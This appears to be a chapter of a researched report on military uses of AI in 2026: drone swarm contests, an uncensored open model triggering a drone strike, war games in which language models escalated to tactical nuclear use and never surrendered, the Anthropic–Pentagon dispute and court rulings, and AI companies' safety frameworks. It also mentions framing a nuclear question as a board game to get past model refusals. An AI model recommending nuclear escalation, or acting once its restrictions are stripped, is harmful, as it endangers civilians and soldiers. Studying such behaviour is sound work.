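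Several AI companies took an interest in the Pentagon's competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. SpaceX and xAI entered, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026) describes OpenAI's role as translating voice commands, not operating the drones or controlling weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models. Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

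OpenAI's limit is narrower than it sounds, because a model that turns "attack the convoy" into instructions does not control a weapon directly, even though the weapon acts on its output. A model used in a war zone without a reliable connection would probably run on the military's own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor it and would have to rely on its contract and its partners' reports. Google's withdrawal was easier to enforce, but it left the work to competitors.

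TechRadar described the contest as six months long and noted that true swarming was largely unproven in combat. On November 19, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced progress but said it would not publish results until the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Weapons and military tools built on open models

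In a demonstration reported by WIRED in February 2026, the American start-up Scout AI gave language models more control. At a military base in California, the company's system received an order to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A model with more than 100 billion parameters divided the order into tasks and passed them to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones. The vehicle drove out and launched the drones. After the drones found the truck, a model on one of them commanded that drone to fly at the truck and detonate its explosive.

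A person had specified the truck as the target, but a model made the identification and triggered the attack. Scout AI said the large model was an open one with its restrictions removed but did not name it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its licence allowed this use. Even if the licence did not, the model's developer had no technical means of stopping Scout AI. The demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, since it involved a single target and no enemy trying to hide it or jam the drones.

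Chinese military researchers have used open models mainly for analysis and planning. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's usage policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the researchers' copy, so the ban depended on users choosing to comply. A few days later, Meta made an exception to the policy for US defence agencies and their contractors.

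In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese military research with DeepSeek's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The reported speed does not show whether the assessments were good. The state arms maker Norinco also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict military use, so using that model for military purposes did not breach its terms. The research papers and product launches suggest what the army and its suppliers want, but do not show that soldiers are using these systems.

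### War games with language models

A language model can affect a war without being connected to a weapon if officers ask it for advice. Researchers have studied this by letting models play national leaders. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

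In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action.
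2. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
3. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference.
4. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the harsher action but did not learn that it was an accident.

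A side won outright once its lead in territory was large enough. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. Attacks on the other country's homeland were much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
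| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser action, while Gemini chose it once. Accidents were common because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. At a 10% chance each time, ten nuclear-level actions have a 65% chance of producing at least one accident.

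In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When games had a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering.

These results partly reflect the game's rules, which rewarded escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, and victory depended on territory rather than on how many people survived. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline.

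Jensen and colleagues tested eight models in a format where no answer earned a reward. They wrote 151 scenarios, expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and the wording, and put each prompt to every model five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

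The gap between 1.9% and 95% is smaller than it looks because Payne's games gave the two players an average of about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Differences in rules, scenarios and models probably account for the rest of the gap.

The answers were also unstable. In the escalation scenarios, only 43% of prompts got the same answer from a model all five times. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that answers could also depend on the language used. Nine models advised a nuclear power on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an English prompt that asked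 for analysis in Japanese produced 37%. Several other models recommended a strike almost every time in any language. The prompt never mentioned civilians, and Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

Experiments like these can show that a model's restraint depends on a deadline or a change of language, which is a good reason not to rely on a single safety test. Governments cannot use them to estimate how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, because the rate changes so much with the set-up. The experiments also leave out the officers who would read the advice and could reject it. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they are more concerned that models will shape the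 options leaders see.

### Arguments for and against autonomous weapons

The main military argument for autonomous weapons is speed. Donovan wants US forces to attack faster than adversaries can cope with, and a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot could lose to one that does not. But speed also leaves people no time to notice a mistake. Two automated forces could turn a misread signal into a battle before either government understood what had happened, much as Payne's players could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

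Autonomous weapons can also save the lives of the soldiers they replace. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon hopes to deter enemies with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones, which would require too many pilots if each needed its own. A drone that chooses its own target can also keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. Critics worry that leaders who risk fewer of their own troops will go to war more readily.

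Supporters also expect greater precision, because a machine does not panic or seek revenge and can wait for a clearer view without putting a soldier at risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, disagrees. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. An image model may recognise a man with a rifle but fail to detect that he is trying to surrender. Precision probably depends heavily on the setting, because a weapon that attacks warships on the open sea has far fewer chances to hit a civilian than one that searches a town for fighters.

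Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign when a language model interprets the order. If a drone kills civilians, the commander could truthfully say that the order was lawful, the contractor that the system passed its tests, and the model's developer that its licence prohibited military use.

The technology is also likely to spread. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but the hobbyist's turret combined a rifle, motors and a commercial AI service. Armed groups can assemble similar weapons from ordinary parts, which makes international rules more desirable but harder to enforce.

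### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban the weapons. In 2018, the United States told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and how forces use it.

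A commander can exercise human judgement in this sense by deciding in advance where, when, how and why to use the weapon, without anyone having to approve each shot. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles can meet the standard if the crew understands it and switches it on in suitable conditions.

A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised systems that defend ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

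Spoken orders make that last exemption hard to apply. An operator who says "destroy the blue truck east of the airfield" has arguably selected a target, while one who says "destroy any enemy vehicles near the airfield" has left the selection to the machine. The same software could carry out both orders. The directive is also an internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind other countries.

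### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its expert group adopted a report on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had praised the August draft for reflecting areas of agreement. But in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, called the adopted version heavily watered down.

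At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as including states that were only open to negotiating one. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia replied that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

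According to Løvold, the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the prohibitions were gone.

The final decision, on November 21, gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward," while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group can now write a detailed text, but the United States or Russia can still veto a binding instrument.

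Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this when they agreed to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

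## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

Because there are no binding international rules on autonomous weapons, an AI company's contract is one of the few ways to forbid a particular military use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. One federal court has since struck down the declaration, while another has upheld a parallel declaration made under a different law.

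### How AI companies entered the military market

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and in February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. By July 2025, the Defense Department had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

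The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history of the government's use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force.

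The prohibitions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of preventing prohibited uses.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

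Anthropic's Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their exchanges were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The department grew more suspicious of Anthropic after a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. According to the district court, before the department took any action, Amodei had assured it that the company did not object to that use.

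Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which the government can use to compel companies to supply what national security requires.

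Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, the ban would have prevented a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer civilian customers' emails. Within a few hours, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, Hegseth and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced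 an agreement in principle to replace Claude with OpenAI's models.

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. Anthropic argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here," two days after signing off on a memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat."

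### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract's wording, along with additions made on March 2.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
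| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws," including with purchased personal data |
| Other uses | Most military and intelligence work | "All lawful purposes" |
| Where the model runs | Systems run by the department, its contractors or cloud providers | Cloud servers only, with OpenAI's own filters |
| What the company can check | Neither the prompts nor the answers | Use of the model, through classifiers and staff with security clearances |

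OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot, so OpenAI's clause might allow its models to be used in some autonomous weapons that Anthropic's terms would prohibit.

OpenAI says its contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government later loosens them. But the published wording gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date.

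On surveillance, OpenAI's first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law defined it. Amodei had objected to existing law because it lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. After widespread criticism, OpenAI added the wording on purchased data. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

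These additions address much of Amodei's specific complaint, though lawyers could still argue over the word "intentional" if a search aimed at foreigners also collected Americans' data. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled explanations that week raised more doubts about what it would do for the government.

OpenAI's wording on weapons is therefore weaker than Anthropic's, but its means of enforcement are stronger, because it can watch for violations and update its filters, whereas Anthropic had to trust the department. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. A drone that has lost its radio link does need an onboard model, but a connected drone could take instructions from a server.

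The arrangement gave OpenAI more power to interfere with a running model than Anthropic ever had, which is hard to reconcile with the department's stated fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The department may have trusted OpenAI more. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater," and he later apologised for the tone. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

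### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two supply chain laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, originally passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
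| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The California judge's March order (Lin, 2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier. The dispute was over the penalties that went beyond this.

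By August the department had produced its justification, a four-page memo by Michael that came after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The district court found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down the department's copy of Claude, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond first.

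The appeals court applied the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic did not need a back door or a bad motive to be a risk. Katsas wrote that the law's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever.

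Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage," so it means something deceptive, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had stressed that AI models are unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But OpenAI's models are unpredictable too, so unpredictability cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

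The different definitions of risk explain much of the split between the courts, but the judges also disagreed about the motive. Hegseth's threat on February 24 supports the appeals court's view, because he tied it to a contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. However, the dispute had been in the news since January, and the announcements attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideological whims," which supports Lin's view. The breadth of Hegseth's ban also supports her view, because stopping a boot maker from using Claude in its civilian business would not protect military software.

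The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the two sides have not announced a settlement.

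### The department's argument

The department's main concern is who answers to the public for the use of force. Its argument has four premises.

1. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide when and how the armed forces fight.
2. The law already limits what the armed forces may do.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use overrules officials who answer to voters, although nobody elected the supplier.
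4. Commanders cannot rely on a product if its maker might object during an operation.

The department concludes that contracts must allow every lawful use, and that it should exclude a supplier that disagrees. To support the fourth premise, Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Such a call would be impractical in combat, though Anthropic was offering a way to relax its limits, not seeking approval over every operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

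These premises are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, but not to punish the first one. Amodei accepted from the start that the department could pick its contractors. In March, Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The second premise is also weaker for autonomous weapons than for most military activity, because the department writes the main policy on them, so "all lawful uses" includes whatever it decides to allow within the laws Congress has passed.

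### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons depends on the quality of today's models.

1. Frontier models still make mistakes that their developers cannot predict.
2. A fully autonomous weapon leaves nobody to catch a mistake before it kills.
3. A company should not knowingly supply a product for a use that puts soldiers and civilians in danger.

Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. Models' advice has changed in war games with a deadline or the language of the prompt. This supports the first premise, although the games tested advice rather than targeting.

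The department can reply that it knows more about weapons than Anthropic does and can test the models itself. A permanent ban could also outlast the faults that justified it. Amodei gave no error rates in the statement, so outsiders cannot judge how far Claude falls short or what result would change Anthropic's mind. An agreed test with a pass mark and an independent tester would have answered both objections better than a ban or a promise to follow the law.

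The objection to surveillance would hold even if the models made no mistakes. The government can already buy scattered records about Americans. Until recently it would have needed many analysts to combine them, but AI can assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life automatically. Lawmakers wrote the rules before this was practical, so in Amodei's view a use can be legal and still damage basic liberties.

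Critics can answer that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it. A company that fills the gap applies its own values, and the next company's values may be worse. Anthropic's best reply is that it was declining a sale, not making a rule for the country, since the department could buy from someone else. That reply depends on competition, because if only one company had a capable model, its refusal would have much the same effect as a law, without anyone having voted for it.

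### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department three days later, so the department would still have a supplier despite Anthropic's refusal.

Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI published contract language that companies usually keep private, and tightened it within days because many people were comparing it with Anthropic's. If Anthropic had quietly signed in January, the clause on purchased data might not exist.

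Losing the contract cost Anthropic little. The two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which was nearly 2% of the company's revenue when it signed and about 0.15% at its autumn 2026 revenue pace. The designation was a much greater threat. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

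Anthropic had a reason to emphasise these losses in court, and Lin's injunction soon limited them. By autumn, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was still about 12 times higher than a year earlier. In April the appeals court had called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But a smaller company might not survive months of such uncertainty, which the September ruling has revived. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

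The refusal also brought Anthropic attention and support, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. This publicity was worth less to the company than the ranking suggests, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did 149 former judges, a group of retired military officers and several technology trade associations. The Clearinghouse lists only one brief for the department, from Thayer. Support from rivals' employees may help Anthropic recruit, but signing a brief doesn't show that they would change jobs. The trade associations were also protecting their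 own members, who feared similar treatment.

Anthropic's strongest protection may have been its next model, Claude Mythos. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over Anthropic in September. The government could replace Claude for ordinary military work within hours, but it was less willing to give up Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws.

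## Company safety frameworks and the release of GPT-6 Astra

AI companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company must have in place if a model has certain dangerous abilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that 13 organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of these companies take some account of how careful their rivals are. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in the most dangerous category of its framework.

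### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. In each area it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For hacking, they look like this:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
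| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Protect the weights from theft during development, and have strong safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development as well, and halt development until it has specified what safeguards are good enough |

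OpenAI decides in four steps whether a model has crossed a threshold and what follows.

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the results show its full ability.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can rule that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower investigation by experts.
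3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe how someone could cause severe harm with it, which safeguards would prevent this, and how well those safeguards performed in tests.
4. The group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The company may bring in outside testers for releases it thinks need closer study. Such a framework makes a company's reasoning easier to follow but leaves the decision with the people who would lose revenue from a delay.

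The framework also explains that OpenAI changed its testing because it was releasing better models more often. The company wanted automated tests that could keep up, backed by occasional deeper studies. This does not show that OpenAI cut any particular test short, and automated tests can cover more cases than a few experts can. But they measure only what their designers thought of in advance, and a faster release schedule leaves less time to find problems the designers missed.

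### Harms below the threshold

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few recorded cases of misuse come close. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the top of the usual range, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the framework's threshold for economic loss.

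OpenAI's framework does not cover disinformation. An earlier version had a category for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and it thought many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI continued to prohibit political manipulation in its other rules and to investigate influence operations. Conventional weapons are not among the framework's three areas either, though nuclear and radiological weapons are on a list for further research. Amazon's framework has a similar emphasis, since the two thresholds that Williams and colleagues quote from it concern weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking.

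OpenAI's framework therefore has no threshold that would have blocked the release of Sora 2 over deceptive videos or kept the company out of the Pentagon's drone contest. Usage policies and contracts cover those cases, but they only limit what customers do after a release. The omission is easier to defend for disinformation, because the evidence that AI-written propaganda changes votes is weak. An autonomous weapon could kill many people, but the usual buyer is a government, and OpenAI wrote its thresholds with terrorists and hackers in mind.

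### Clauses about competitors

In the same revision, OpenAI added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, subject to four conditions.

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
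- It must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to prove this.

Rivals can also influence the decision less publicly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight it gives that risk.

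Williams and colleagues found related provisions at five other companies.

| Company | How other models could affect its safeguards, as of October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards; it would then press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | It may relax the security around a model if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
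| Meta | It counts a catastrophic threat as critical only if the threat would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | It measures what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The only exception based on competitors' actions was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader clause in the table dates from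 October 2024.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as an automatic trigger and the new one as a choice of flexible responses.

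Anthropic promised more information in place of the trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic says version 3.2 in April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors."

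Critics objected more to the timing of the reasoning than to the reasoning itself. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic could have made its promise depend on rivals from the start. The commenter called the change "massive" because Anthropic had presented the promise as unconditional. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would break under pressure protects nobody. But a risk report only gives outsiders better grounds for complaint, without the specific action they could demand under the old trigger.

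### Why small increases add up

The argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already get what they want from a rival with no safeguards, a company that keeps strict safeguards inconveniences its own customers without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitive but think it is very hard to establish in practice.

A company would first have to show that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. Judging a competitor's closed model is harder, although anyone can test an open-weight one. The company would also have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

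Even if both were true, lowering the safeguards could still help attackers. They might not know about the rival's weaker model. They might also find it hard to switch. For example, a criminal without a large server would struggle to run an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3. Or they might get further by combining two models than by using either alone. According to GovAI's brief, a second model would probably add something.

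Comparing models only with their competitors also lets small increases in risk add up, which the brief calls a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose the first company to release a dangerous model adds 5 points of risk, and four followers add 1 point each. Each follower can honestly use its competitor clause because the risk it adds is small. Each addition also looks smaller as the total grows, since the first follower raises the total by 20%, from 5 to 6, and the last by only 12.5%, from 8 to 9. Together, the four followers raise the risk by 80%.

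A fixed starting point would avoid this. OpenAI already uses one for its biological threshold, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. By that standard, the last follower would have to justify contributing to a total of 9. The competitor clause instead measures risk against rivals' most recent releases.

Safeguards could also fall across the industry at once. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, every other company with such a clause has a reason to relax its own rules, so the least responsible developer sets the standard. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it, because a company can meet the requirement by doing slightly better than a very unsafe rival. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more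 passengers.

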